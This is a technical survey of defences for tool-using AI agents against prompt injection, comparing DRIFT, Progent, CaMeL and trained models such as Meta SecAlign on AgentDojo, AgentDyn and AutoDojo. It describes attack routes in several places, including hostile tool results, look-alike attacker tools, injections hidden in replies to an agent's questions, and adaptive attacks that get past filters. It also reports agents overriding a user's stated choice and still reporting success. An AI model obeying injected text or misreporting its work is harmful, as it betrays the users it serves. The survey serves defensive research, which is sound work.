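Even correct labels cover only the data that passes from one value to another. Suppose an agent emails a clinic only if a private test result is positive. The email reveals the result even if its text contains nothing private. Costa and colleagues' proof does not cover such indirect leaks, because preventing them would essentially mean banning any call outsiders can observe once the agent has read something secret.

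Ma and colleagues found 51 successful attacks against ROPE across both benchmarks and all the models. In 21, the harm was in text sent to a permitted recipient, usually a phishing link in a message to a colleague the user had named. In seven, the user had let untrusted data alone determine a sensitive value. In the other 23, the agent made no harmful tool call but recommended the attacker's hotel in its reply to the user.

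COBRA has similar limits. It can't judge whether a permitted comment is offensive, or reliably check a price that appears on the screen but not in the web request. In 13 of 1,223 attacks from MCPTox, a benchmark of malicious tools, the call was identical to a legitimate one and the harm happened inside the tool. COBRA also doesn't check programs that send email directly or write to the user's disk, since neither action uses a web request or an MCP call.

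A false summary gets past all these rules because the user asked for text derived from untrusted data. Costa and colleagues note that one hostile email can make the reader return an empty summary, which the agent then sends to a colleague. Requiring the message to be trusted would prevent this, but it would also block every accurate summary of outside email. If the summary is for the user, Fides doesn't check it by default, because it treats replies to the user as harmless.

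## Letting tool results change the plan, under limits

Rules about arguments make a fixed plan safer, but they don't let the agent add an unforeseen step, such as logging in at a shop's checkout. A purchase that needs such a step is a dynamic task, in which the agent learns what actions are necessary only after reading some tool results. To finish it, the agent has to let a tool result change its plan.

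An agent that ignores every instruction in its tool results would also ignore a shop's login instructions. AgentDyn, by Li and colleagues, points out that most of the third-party instructions an agent encounters are helpful. The same sentence may be trustworthy on a shop's checkout page and suspicious in a customer review. In the paper's tests, agents completed almost no tasks when their filters couldn't distinguish helpful instructions from malicious ones.

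In the ordinary loop, nobody approves a change of plan. The designs below assign that decision to a fixed rule, a model or the user.

### DRIFT: a model judges each departure

*DRIFT* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system with three parts. A planner reads only the user's request and writes a short list of tool calls, with a checklist for the arguments of each. A validator compares every call the agent proposes with that plan. An isolator examines each tool result and masks any instruction that conflicts with the request before the result enters the agent's memory.

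Suppose a user asks for a particular keyboard (the example is invented):

1. The planner lists three calls: search the shop, add the keyboard to the cart, and check out.
2. The checkout tool returns a message that the user must log in first. The isolator finds no conflict with the request and leaves the message in place.
3. The agent proposes a login, which isn't in the plan. A model sorts tools into three classes: "read" tools only retrieve data, "write" tools change it, and "execute" tools involve third parties, as sending an email does.
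4. A read-only call would pass automatically. A login is more than that, so the validator, which is also a language model, judges whether it fits the request. If it does, the system adds the login to the plan and runs it.
5. Suppose a product review also told the agent to email the user's order history to a stranger, and the isolator missed it. The validator should find that this email has nothing to do with buying a keyboard, and the system then asks the user.

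The checklist guards against attacks that use a planned tool with different arguments. If the user asked for a flight from Paris to London, an injection can't change the request to a flight from London to New York. The isolator also guards against attacks that involve no tool call, such as an instruction to recommend a certain hotel in the final answer.

Li and colleagues tested the parts separately on AgentDojo, with GPT-4o mini as the agent. They had no real users, so they counted every question to the user as a refusal.

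| Parts in use | Benign utility | Utility under attack | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.6% | 48.3% | 30.7% |
| Planner, with its plan fixed | 43.2% | 36.2% | 2.1% |
| Planner and validator | 58.5% | 45.8% | 5.4% |
| Planner, validator and isolator | 57.3% | 50.9% | 1.4% |
| Isolator only | 61.5% | 50.1% | 9.0% |

Letting the validator approve departures from the plan recovered about three quarters of the benign utility that the fixed plan had lost, but attacks succeeded two and a half times as often. The isolator more than offset this increase, but it is a detector, so it helps only when it recognises the attacker's text.

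Approving departures from the plan helped most on longer tasks. With a fixed plan, success fell sharply once a task needed three or more calls, while with the validator it stayed fairly stable. But AgentDojo contains few dynamic tasks. On AgentDyn, which three of the same researchers helped build, DRIFT lost much of its usefulness because it still relied heavily on its first plan. The validator may therefore refuse a login that the user would have approved.

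Read-only calls aren't always safe to allow either. The model may class a tool that opens web pages as "read", although the web address can carry private data out. Even a read that leaks nothing itself can bring in more untrusted text, or private data that a later permitted message could leak.

### Progent: code checks whether permissions grow

*Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the ordinary agent loop but limits the agent's tool calls with a policy. The policy is a list of rules that allow or forbid calls to a tool depending on the arguments, and ordinary code blocks any call that no rule allows. A model writes the first policy from the user's request. After a tool call, a model may read the result and propose a new policy.

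Their main example is an action-open request. The user asks the agent to carry out the tasks in an email from Alice.

1. The first policy allows only a search for that email.
2. The email asks for a summary of the user's recent mail, posted to the user's own Slack account. The model proposes a policy that also allows reading mail, looking up Slack details and posting on Slack. This adds permissions, so it needs approval.
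3. The agent looks up the user's Slack name. The model proposes restricting posts to that recipient. This only removes permissions, so it takes effect automatically.
4. One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the inbox to an outsider. If the model is fooled and proposes allowing outgoing email, that is another addition and needs approval. Without approval, the code blocks the email.
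5. The agent posts the summary on Slack, which the policy allows.

An SMT solver, a program that checks logical formulas, decides whether a proposal adds permissions. Let A(P) be the set of calls that policy P allows. A new policy P′ is a narrowing if

A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

To test this, the solver checks for every tool that

∀v: Φ_{P′}(v) ⇒ Φ_P(v),

where v is any set of arguments, and Φ_P(v) is true if at least one rule in P allows the call and none forbids it. A proposal that removes ten permissions and adds one fails the test and counts as an expansion. The permitted set can therefore only shrink between approvals, a property that Shi and colleagues call monotonic confinement.

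The solver determines whether permissions grow, but it cannot determine whether the growth is legitimate. It treats the Slack permissions in step 2 and the outgoing email in step 4 as the same kind of change. Automatic narrowing can also go wrong if the previous policy was too broad. Between steps 2 and 3, the policy allows Slack messages to anyone, so hostile text read at that point could narrow the recipient to an attacker's account without triggering a request for approval.

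The two systems treat the same events differently:

| Event | DRIFT | Progent |
|---|---|---|
| The agent proposes a read-only call outside the plan or policy | The call passes | The code blocks it unless a standing rule allows it |
| The agent proposes another call outside the plan or policy | A model judges it, and the user decides if the model objects | The code blocks it until someone approves a broader policy |
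| A tool result contains injected text | A model tries to mask it | The text stays in the agent's context |

### When a model gives the approval

*Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile text in a tool result may lead Progent's update step to relax its own restrictions. The solver prevents this from happening silently, but only if whoever receives the request to expand permissions can refuse it. In their main tests, Shi and colleagues approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user, so the guarantee gave no protection. Attack success on AgentDojo still fell from 39.9% to 1.0%, but this depended on the policy model mostly not proposing what the attacker wanted.

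Keeping untrusted text away from the model that approves policy updates helps. In Progent, a model first decides whether an update is needed by reading the request and the tool call but not the result. A model reads the result and writes a new policy only if the decision is to update.

A validator model can approve an attack without reading the attacker's text. In DRIFT, the validator judges calls written by the agent, which may already have been hijacked. The attacker only needs a call that looks like part of the task. An order from the attacker's shop fits a request for "a good keyboard" as well as any other order does, and almost any action fits a request to do everything on a list.

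Shi and colleagues found this pattern in Progent's remaining failures on ASB, another agent security benchmark. Most of the attackers' tools had names and descriptions very similar to those of legitimate tools and seemed closely related to the task. The researchers doubt that even a person could tell them apart without knowing beforehand which tools to trust.

Li and colleagues tested attacks designed to get past DRIFT. They considered the isolator the only part an attacker could target, so they tried to fool it with handwritten injections and with an automatic method that rewrites an attack until it works. Attack success rose from 1.4% to about 2% with each method. This is some evidence of robustness, but the tests left out calls designed to look acceptable to the validator, which seem the more natural way to attack DRIFT.

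### Asking the user

The user knows things that no model can read in the request, such as whether they wanted an email sent. In Progent's tests, the attack success rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion of it. The test assumed a user with strong security awareness, who would never allow payments to arbitrary recipients and would reject any malicious address. The result is therefore a best case for user approval and is weak evidence of how well it would work with ordinary users.

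Only 6% of Progent's policy updates on AgentDojo were expansions. If only expansions need approval, an agent that proposes seven updates per task would make about eight approval requests a day for a user who runs 20 tasks. It would make 140 if it asked before each of seven calls per task. The update and task counts are invented, and 6% is probably too low for dynamic tasks. The researchers had also allowed non-sensitive read-only tools in advance.

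Frequent requests lead to confirmation fatigue. Suppose one request in 500 comes from an attack. A user who approves everything is right 99.8% of the time and saves the effort of checking. The user may also not notice the mistake, since a hijacked agent often still completes the user's task. In the Slack example, the user would have received the summary even if the agent had also sent the inbox to a stranger.

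User approval works best when requests are rare and the user can judge the action without relying on the text that prompted it. Most people can tell whether they meant to email a stranger, but they need a second source to check the account number on a bill. Ordinary code, not the agent, should write the approval request, because a hijacked agent could describe the action misleadingly. Showing the user which tool result prompted the change also helps.

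Progent lets users approve wider permissions in advance for particular tools, such as those that read only trusted local files, so a person doesn't have to approve each change.

### When the answer carries an injection

*ASPI* (Sehwag, Shan and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an agent gives attackers another opening when it asks for missing information. It took tasks from AgentDojo and deleted one detail from each request, such as a date or a recipient, so that the agent had to ask for it. A simulated user supplied the detail, and in the attacks the reply also contained the attacker's instruction. The benchmark has 728 combinations of task and attack.

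| Model | Attack success, complete request and injection in a tool result | Attack success, injection in the reply to the agent's question |
|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.8% | 34.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 24.3% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 2.2% | 35.7% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 11.1% | 63.1% |

Claude Opus 4.7 stayed near zero in both conditions, but most of the ten models became much easier to attack.

The increase seems to come mainly from agents trusting answers they have requested, which is usually reasonable because those answers are supposed to come from the user. When Sehwag and colleagues kept the injection in an ordinary tool result and changed only whether the agent had asked a question, the effect was small and inconsistent. It was an increase of a few points for the Gemini models, about zero for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7, and a decrease for DeepSeek and Qwen.

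The danger depends on whether an attacker can get text into the reply. Sehwag and colleagues describe three ways this could happen. The user might look up the answer in a document that an attacker has altered and pass on a hidden instruction along with it. An agent in a group chat might accept an answer from any member. In other systems, the reply passes through forms or other software that an attacker can influence. The first route requires no access to the user's account, but the user would have to copy the instruction without noticing it.

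Two defences helped only partly. For Gemini 3 Flash, a filter that scanned messages for injections reduced attack success from 35.7% to 27.0%, and limiting the available tools reduced it to 23.9%. Filtering is hard because the useful answer and the malicious instruction arrive in the same message, and limiting tools only goes so far because the agent still needs some of them.

A restricted answer format looks more promising, though the study didn't test it. About 68% of the deleted details were dates or times, recipients, destinations or identifiers. A calendar field, a contact list or another checked field could collect many of these without passing any free text to the agent. An approval needs only a "yes" or "no", so the ASPI results, which warn about free-text answers, don't count against approval buttons.

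### Training the model to resist

Some researchers would rather keep the full loop and train the model to ignore injections. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) argue in *Self-Reflection Fine-Tuning* that restricting the system often takes substantial engineering and doesn't transfer well to other applications. A well-trained model could follow the shop's login request and ignore the malicious review without a list of permitted actions. It might also resist an injected instruction that distorts only its answer. Progent doesn't try to prevent that kind of attack because it involves no tool call.

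SecAlign, one of the best-known training methods, uses pairs of answers to a prompt that contains an injection. One answer, y₊, follows the user, and the other, y₋, follows the injection. Training uses direct preference optimisation, which minimises

−log σ( β [ log π(y₊|x)/π₀(y₊|x) − log π(y₋|x)/π₀(y₋|x) ] ),

where x is the prompt, π is the model in training, π₀ is the model before training, σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the preferences count. This makes the answer that follows the user more likely relative to the one that obeys the injection. Meta SecAlign extends the method with a separate role for untrusted input in the model's prompt format, so that the surrounding software can mark a tool result as data. The model still has to learn to respect the mark.

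Wang and colleagues argue that such methods teach a model to recognise familiar patterns and suppress outside instructions too rigidly. They instead train a model on its own mistakes. They insert injections into records of successful tasks and let the model propose actions. A stronger model then explains why the correct action is better than the proposed ones, and the first model learns to produce both the explanation and the correct action. On AgentDojo, this training reduced the attack success rate from 7.6% to 1.3% for a small Llama model and from 17.0% to 1.1% for a small Qwen model.

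Models trained to resist injection are more vulnerable when the attacker adapts. On another benchmark, an attack program that learns from its failures succeeded against Meta SecAlign more than 60% of the time, but less than 20% of the time against the model that Wang and colleagues had trained. *Learning to Inject* (Chen, Zhang and Tramèr, 2026) found that a set of fixed attacks never succeeded against the 70-billion-parameter Meta SecAlign, but an optimised attack succeeded in 21.9% of cases.

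Nasr and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in 2025 on a wider range of defences. According to SC Media, they tested 12, and human attackers got past all of them. They also ran an automated search in which a language model repeatedly varies the attack. Chen and colleagues note that this search assumes the attacker can see the agent's full output, which someone who plants text on a web page usually can't. The automated results may therefore overstate what an outsider can do, though an attacker can often practise on their own copy of a commercial agent.

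The newest models resist some injections very well. Lia and Roy Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, placed several kinds of text in a simulated set of apps and tested 16 models. One kind was an ordinary injection, which asked for an action outside the task. Another was a request from someone involved in the task, such as a contact, to change something the user had already decided. In one task, the user chooses a new password and a contact emails to say the agent should set a different one.

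| Model | Tasks passed, nothing added | With injected text | With a request from someone without authority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 96.6% | 93.7% | 45.6% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 90.8% | 90.7% | 66.7% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 92.4% | 85.4% | 24.9% |

Averaged over all 16 models, injected text made models fail 9.7% of the tasks they had otherwise passed, and requests from people without authority made them fail 42.2%. The failure rate for injected text was 3.6% when it appeared in emails and 24.3% when it appeared in text messages, which suggests that some models have learned where injections usually appear more than they have learned to judge who may give orders.

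The test may exaggerate the effect somewhat. In most scenarios, Lia and Roy Dipta added a sentence telling the agent to read the user's texts or emails, which could imply that those messages contained relevant instructions. They also wrote all the requests themselves. Even so, the user had stated what they wanted, and the agents often overrode that instruction and reported success.

Restricting the arguments of tool calls would handle many of these cases without judging the sender. If the new password has to come from the user's request, the code rejects any other password, however reasonable the email sounds. This works only for decisions the user has already made. If the user tells the agent to arrange a meeting with a colleague and adapt to the colleague's wishes, the colleague has some authority, and the designer has to specify how much.

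### What deployed agents use

A 2026 Sophos article in SC Media states that no mainstream agent product has adopted CaMeL or the dual LLM pattern. It names Claude Code, Cursor, Hermes, GitHub Copilot's agent and Gemini CLI, but doesn't explain how its author checked this. The list is mostly programming tools and includes no browser agents, so it's weak evidence about assistants that read mail or shop online.

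The answer also depends on what counts as adoption. The article describes CaMeL as a system in which a model proposes actions and a policy engine outside the model decides whether to run them. Progent also fits that description, but its agent can read untrusted text and then choose its next action, which CaMeL's planner never does. A product could therefore have strict permission rules and still lack the separation that gives CaMeL its guarantee.

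The claim is plausible for the products it names, since programming is particularly hard to plan in advance. According to the article, most of these products instead offer a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the agent can reach, but leave it switched off by default. Claude Code's sandbox enforces its limits through the operating system. OpenClaw, another agent, can run its tool calls in separate containers, though according to its documentation this isn't a perfect security boundary.

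Inside a sandbox, the agent can change its plan any number of times without anyone's approval. The sandbox limits the damage an injection can do, but it doesn't stop the agent from misusing access that the task requires. If the task requires a password and internet access, an injection can still make the agent send the password out.

The article therefore recommends keeping passwords and access keys in a separate program. The agent asks for an action such as listing firewall rules, and that program adds the key and makes the call. If the agent can still write the web request, an injection could send the request and the key to an attacker's server. In the stricter version, the agent chooses only a tool and its parameters, and the separate program sets the address and everything else. The article found no single project that provides all of this.

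Developers can add controlled changes of plan to existing agents. Shi and colleagues connected Progent to LangChain and OpenAI's Agents SDK, two toolkits for building agents, with small code changes. For OpenHands, a finished agent product, they routed the agent's traffic through a separate program and left the agent unchanged. The second method is easier for users, but it can't restrict tools built into the agent, because calls to those tools don't pass through the separate program.

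## Measuring what the restriction costs

Adding Progent to an existing agent can reduce the number of tasks it completes, and in published tests the size of the reduction depends heavily on the choice of tasks. When Ma and colleagues tested Progent with GPT-4o mini, benign utility fell from 66.7% to 63.2% on AgentDojo tasks, but from 46.7% to 6.7% on AgentDyn tasks.

### Why AgentDojo favours fixed plans

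AgentDojo's four environments have 74 tools in all. Within each environment, Debenedetti and colleagues paired every user task with every attacker goal.

| Environment | User tasks | Attacker goals | Attacked cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office work (email, calendar, files) | 40 | 6 | 240 |
| Messaging | 21 | 5 | 105 |
| Travel | 20 | 7 | 140 |
| Banking | 16 | 9 | 144 |
| Total | 97 | 27 | 629 |

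Li and colleagues count only 6 of the 97 tasks as requiring replanning, so a design that cannot replan can lose only about 6 points on this benchmark, however much usefulness it would lose in real use.

The simulated emails and web pages also contain few legitimate instructions, so a defence that ignores every instruction in a tool result loses little.

*Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) reports two defects in the benchmark. In some attacked cases, the injection replaces text that the task needs, such as the items and amounts on a bill, so even an agent that ignores the injection can't pay the bill. Some success checks are also too strict. In one task, the agent has to send a colleague a summary of an article, and the check requires exactly one new message in the colleague's inbox. An agent that sends the correct summary and a second message fails.

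Correcting these defects raised the utility under attack of an undefended GPT-4o from 60.9% to 72.2%, a gain of 11 points, which the paper reports as a relative gain of more than 18%. Part of the gain comes from changing what counts as success. AgentDojo deliberately excludes runs with harmful side effects from utility under attack, and a second message can be such a side effect. The overwritten bills are clearly a mistake, but they affect only attacked runs. Benign utility is therefore the safer figure for judging how much usefulness a restriction removes.

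Bhagwatkar and colleagues also count 949 attacked cases instead of 629. The extra 320 would correspond to eight more attacker goals tested against each of the 40 office tasks. Attack success rates from papers with different counts aren't directly comparable.

### AgentDyn

Li and colleagues wrote AgentDyn's 60 tasks by hand, with 20 each for online shopping, GitHub and everyday errands. Every task requires replanning and includes at least one helpful third-party instruction that the agent has to read. The average task involves about three applications and offers 33 tools, compared with 20 tools in AgentDojo.

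The environments react to what the agent does. For example, if it fills in a web form to request an invoice, an email with the invoice arrives in the inbox. Li and colleagues put injections only where an outsider could plausibly write, such as in an advertisement on a web page. In AgentDojo, by contrast, an injection can appear in the main text of a colleague's website, where the colleague might have written it. Li and colleagues pair their tasks with 28 attacker goals, which gives 560 attacked cases.

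The table shows the results with GPT-4o, except in the last row.

| Defence | Tasks completed (of 60) | Benign utility | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32 | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| Tool filter | 5 | 8.3% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 4 | 6.7% | 1.7% |
| DRIFT | 18 | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| Meta SecAlign 70B (a different model) | 33 | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL failed all 60 tasks with each of the twelve models that Li and colleagues tried, largely because they chose tasks that all need a step that a program written in advance is likely to lack. This is good evidence of what happens when a task requires replanning, but it doesn't show how many real requests do. Ma and colleagues left CaMeL out of their own AgentDyn tests because it needs extensive policies for each environment, so a lack of suitable policies may also have contributed to the failures. The 0% attack success rate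 isn't evidence of security, because the agent completed no tasks.

The tool filter failed for a similar reason. It had removed tools that the agent turned out to need. Progent scored low for a different reason. Li and colleagues found that its model struggled to assign the right permissions when there were many tools, and the errors accumulated until the policy blocked almost every useful tool. This could happen even on a long task whose steps were all foreseeable. AgentDyn's tasks are more dynamic than AgentDojo's, but they are also longer and involve more tools, so the drop in scores between the benchmarks doesn't isolate the effect of replanning.

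Meta SecAlign completed the most tasks, but it is Llama 3.3 70B with additional training, and the original Llama completed only 10% of the tasks. The training probably improved how the model uses tools in general, so we can't tell from this row how much usefulness the model loses by resisting injections. Li and colleagues think such training may be the more practical defence. However, they tested it with a fixed attack, and in other tests adaptive attacks have succeeded much more often against the same model.

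DRIFT scored best of the four system-level designs, and three of its authors also worked on AgentDyn. There is little sign of favouritism in the scores, since DRIFT completed 14 fewer tasks than the undefended agent, and PIGuard, a filter by some of the same researchers, left GPT-4o with a benign utility of 10.0%. But AgentDyn consists entirely of dynamic tasks, which suits a design that can revise its plan.

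Every agent in the tests was also told not to ask the user for confirmation, which put designs that rely on the user, such as DRIFT, at a disadvantage. In some tasks, the user would presumably have approved a call that DRIFT's validator rejected.

### Newer models in the same test

GPT-4o dates from 2024. Li and colleagues emphasised older models because newer ones have probably seen the standard attack text in training. Their appendix also includes models from 2025:

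| Model | Benign utility, undefended | Benign utility, Progent | Benign utility, DRIFT | Attack success, undefended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 65.0% | 23.3% | 10.0% | 0.4% |
| GPT-5.1 | 61.7% | 15.0% | 1.7% | 5.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.7% | 16.7% | 28.3% | 0.9% |

A stronger model didn't reliably make the restricted agent more useful. With Claude Sonnet 4.5, DRIFT lowered completed tasks from 43 to 17, while the attack success rate fell only from 0.9% to 0.2%. If this were the only attack an agent faced, that reduction wouldn't justify losing so many tasks. Attacks that Li and colleagues tailored to their scenarios succeeded against the undefended Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 3.0% of cases. They believe attack research currently lags behind defence research, so these rates probably understate what a determined attacker could do.

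The test setup can affect scores as much as the defence does. Li and colleagues report a benign utility of 23.3% for an undefended Qwen3-235B, whereas the ROPE paper reports 65.0% for a model of that name on the same benchmark. The two tests may have used different versions of the model or different tool-call formats. In Li and colleagues' tests, DRIFT even appeared to improve Qwen3-235B, raising its score to 36.7%. Estimates of how much a restriction reduces utility are more reliable when the scores come from the same paper, or better still from your own runs.

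### AutoDojo

AgentDojo's standard attack always uses much the same text, so even a simple filter can look secure. Bhagwatkar and colleagues had a model rewrite each tool result without anything that looked like an injection. This stopped every standard attack on GPT-4o, while benign utility fell from 83.0% to 74.1%. They then tried a sequence of stronger attacks on the messaging tasks, ending with one that adapted to the filter, and the attacks succeeded in 30% of the cases.

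AutoDojo automates this kind of adaptation. A model writes a new version of the injection in each of six rounds, with each version's success rate as its only feedback. An outsider could get similar feedback by counting the payments that arrive in their account. Ma and colleagues tested ten defences with five models on 57 of AgentDojo's tasks. They left out the office environment because its long documents often caused agents to complete neither the user's task nor the attacker's. The results therefore don't cover email and calendar assistants, which are among the most likely uses of a restricted design.

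| Model | No defence | Progent | DRIFT | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 66.7% | 63.2% | 49.1% | 26.3% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 77.2% | 73.7% | 50.9% | 52.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.2% | 57.9% | 66.7% | 28.1% |
| DeepSeek v4 Flash | 89.5% | 78.9% | 59.6% | 38.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 70.2% | 63.2% | 45.6% | 40.4% |

CaMeL lost between 25 and 51 points of benign utility, the largest loss of any defence on four of the five models. On GPT-5.4 mini, PIGuard lost more. The main text of the paper reports that DRIFT lost 18 points on GPT-4o mini and 25 on Claude Haiku 4.5, and that Progent lost up to 7, but these figures leave out two of the models. On DeepSeek v4 Flash, DRIFT lost 30 points and Progent lost 11. DRIFT's apparent gain of two tasks on Gemini 2.5 Flash is too small to mean anything.

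CaMeL's losses are far too large to come from replanning, because so few AgentDojo tasks require it. The scores for each environment suggest another cause. The table shows these scores for the three newer models, first without a defense and then with CaMeL.

| Environment | GPT-5.4 mini | DeepSeek v4 Flash | Claude Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messaging | 95.2% → 42.9% | 95.2% → 19.0% | 95.2% → 23.8% |
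| Banking | 62.5% → 43.8% | 93.8% → 37.5% | 56.3% → 43.8% |
| Travel | 70.0% → 70.0% | 80.0% → 60.0% | 55.0% → 55.0% |

Most travel tasks are fully specified and ask only for a recommendation, and two of the three models lost nothing on them. None of the messaging tasks are fully specified. They typically require the agent to take information from a message or web page and use it in a consequential action, such as inviting the person whose address appears on a website. CaMeL's policies are likely to block many of these actions. Scores on travel also fell sharply for GPT-4o mini (from 65% to 10%) and Gemini 2.5 Flash (from 60% to 25%), which suggests badly written programs. A developer with a capable planner and mostly read-only requests might therefore lose very little usefulness.

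### Attack success by class of request

The next table shows how often AutoDojo's attacks succeeded against GPT-4o mini.

| Defence | Action-open (24 cases) | Parameter-open (238 cases) | Fully specified (127 cases) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 79.2% | 60.5% | 32.3% |
| PIGuard | 54.2% | 31.1% | 17.3% |
| Progent | 8.3% | 10.1% | 3.1% |
| DRIFT | 4.2% | 8.0% | 3.9% |
| CaMeL | 0% | 0% | 0% |

PIGuard blocked the standard attack completely, but the adaptive attack succeeded in 28.0% of cases. Attack success against DRIFT, which also relies on a model to recognise injected text, rose from 2.6% to 6.4%. An injection is easier to disguise as ordinary data when the request leaves more to outside content. Adapting the attack didn't help against Progent (8.2% success with the standard attack, 7.7% with the adaptive one) or against CaMeL.

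The action-open column is the weakest evidence, because its 24 cases come from only four user tasks. With DeepSeek v4 Flash, Progent let through 5 of the 24. The low rates for Progent and DRIFT also partly reflect their read-only permissions on many such requests. Ma and colleagues break down attack success by class but not benign utility, so a developer can't tell from their results how much utility would fall for each kind of request.

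### Testing your own agent

Because the results vary so much with the tasks, the model and the setup, a developer needs to run the comparison on their own agent:

1. Draw a random sample of real requests from the agent's logs, including ones that failed. Tasks that the developer makes up will tend to have foreseeable steps. For a new agent, a short trial with real users can supply the requests.
2. Recreate each request in a test environment that resets after every run. Write code that checks whether the agent achieved the goal, for example whether it paid the right amount to the right account. Bhagwatkar and colleagues recommend checks of this kind over exact counts.
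3. Run every task with and without the restriction, keeping the model, the tools and the rest of the instructions the same. Repeat each run a few times, because agents don't behave identically every time.
4. Read the logs of the failed runs and assign each failure a cause.
5. Record the model calls, tokens, waiting time and questions to the user.
6. Repeat the runs with injections, in places where an outsider could really write, without overwriting anything the task needs. Include attacks that adapt to the defence.

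If the agent may ask questions, the test needs a person or a simulated user to answer them. Tasks that the agent completes only after asking a question should be counted separately, because they require some effort from the user but are still more useful than failures.

In step 4, most failures have one of three causes, and each calls for a different remedy:

| Cause | How to recognise it | What may help |
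|---|---|---|
| Blocked step | The task needs an action that the restriction doesn't permit | A wider rule, a planned fallback or a looser pattern |
| Bad plan | A permitted plan would have worked, but the planner wrote a different one | Better tool descriptions or a stronger planner |
| Weak model | The unrestricted agent usually fails too, or the reader misunderstands a text | A better model |

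When a run ends without completing the task, the logs may not show whether the restriction blocked a necessary step or the planner wrote a bad plan. To find out, the developer can write a plan by hand, using only what the planner knew, and run it under the restriction. If it works, the planner's plan was the problem. If nobody can write a plan that works, the restriction rules out the task.

Bhagwatkar and colleagues did a small analysis of this kind for their filter. They found nine tasks on which benign utility had dropped in at least two of three repetitions. In two of them, the filter had removed information the agent needed. They attributed the other seven to agent mistakes, because the necessary information was still there. But if the agent repeatedly makes those mistakes only when the filter is on, the rewritten text may be causing them. Running the unrestricted agent several more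 times on those seven tasks would show how often it makes the same mistakes anyway.

Restricting tool feedback can add considerable computation. Bhagwatkar and colleagues found that on AgentDojo with GPT-4o, CaMeL used 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as the undefended agent. On the attacked banking and messaging tasks, CaMeL took 8,417 seconds, about two and a half times as long as their filter.

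The cost per completed task is often more informative than the cost per run. Suppose, using invented task counts, that an unrestricted agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and a restricted one completes 60, at 2.8 times the price per run. Each task the restricted agent completes then costs about 3.7 times as much (2.8 × 80/60).

### How much 60 tasks can tell you

If an agent completes a share p of n randomly chosen tasks, an approximate 95% interval for its true success rate is

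p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n).

The undefended GPT-4o completed 32 of AgentDyn's 60 tasks. The formula gives a completion rate of 53.3% ± 12.6 points, or about 41% to 66%. Narrowing the margin to ± 5 points would take about 384 tasks.

The formula fails when an agent completes no tasks at all, because it then gives an interval of zero width. In that case, the question is how high the true rate could be if 60 failures in a row are still reasonably likely. If "reasonably likely" means a probability of at least 5%, the limit is the solution of

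(1 − p)⁶⁰ = 0.05,

which is p ≈ 4.9%. Even after 60 failures, a true success rate of about 5% is still possible. The same calculation applies to a defence that stops 60 attacks out of 60.

Small differences between papers are therefore unsurprising. For GPT-4o mini with ROPE, the ROPE paper reports a benign utility of 36.7% on AgentDyn (22 tasks), while AutoDojo, by largely the same authors, reports 43.3% (26 tasks).

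Running both agents on the same tasks makes the comparison more precise, because some tasks are hard for both. Let b be the number of tasks that only the unrestricted agent completes and c the number that only the restricted one completes. The restriction then costs (b − c)/n, with an approximate 95% interval of

(b − c)/n ± 1.96 √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n.

GPT-4o completed 14 fewer tasks with DRIFT than without it, a loss of 23 points. If the two agents had run on separate samples, the interval would be about 6 to 40 points. If 17 tasks succeeded only without DRIFT and 3 only with it (an invented split that matches the 14-task difference), a task-by-task comparison would give an interval of about 10 to 37 points. Both intervals are entirely above zero, but the size of the loss remains quite uncertain.

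Repeating the same 60 tasks five times doesn't provide 300 independent results. Repetition averages out random variation in the agent's performance on each task, but it doesn't correct a sample that has too many shopping requests. Likewise, AgentDyn's 560 attacked cases combine only 60 tasks and 28 attacker goals, so they provide less information than 560 independent tests would. None of these intervals account for the possibility that the benchmark's tasks differ from what users ask for.

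### How the share of dynamic tasks changes the result

The published scores can still give a rough forecast. Let d be the share of an agent's requests that are dynamic, U_f its benign utility on foreseeable tasks and U_d its benign utility on dynamic ones. Its expected utility is

U = (1 − d) U_f + d U_d.

The table uses GPT-4o mini's scores. AutoDojo's 57 AgentDojo tasks represent foreseeable requests, and AgentDyn represents dynamic ones. CaMeL's score on dynamic tasks comes from Li and colleagues, and the other scores come from Ma and colleagues. The three shares of dynamic tasks are invented.

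| Defence | 5% dynamic | 20% dynamic | 50% dynamic |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 66% | 63% | 57% |
| Progent | 60% | 52% | 35% |
| DRIFT | 48% | 43% | 34% |
| CaMeL | 25% | 21% | 13% |

Progent completes many more tasks than DRIFT when few requests are dynamic, but DRIFT completes more once over about 55% of requests are dynamic. Progent's loss relative to the undefended agent grows fastest, from 5 points in the first column to 22 in the last.

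CaMeL's loss grows only from 41 points to 44, because with this model it already fails most foreseeable tasks. A developer using such a model should improve the planner and the policies before working on replanning. With a stronger planner, the share of dynamic tasks matters more. GPT-5.5 completed 73.2% of AgentDojo's tasks with CaMeL in the tests of agents that call other agents. If it still completed no dynamic tasks, its expected utility would fall to 59% if 20% of tasks were dynamic and to 37% if 50% were.

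These forecasts probably exaggerate the effect of replanning, since AgentDyn's tasks are also longer and involve more tools. A developer can replace the benchmark scores with their own results and estimate d from the same sample of requests. For each request, the planner writes a plan before the unrestricted agent runs. If the agent succeeds but needed a step that the plan doesn't contain, the request counts as dynamic for that planner. Someone has to check that the step was necessary, because agents also make calls they don't need.

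If 12 of 60 requests are dynamic, the estimated share is 20%, with a range of about 10% to 30%. For Progent with GPT-4o mini, that range alone means expected utility could be anywhere from 46% to 58%.
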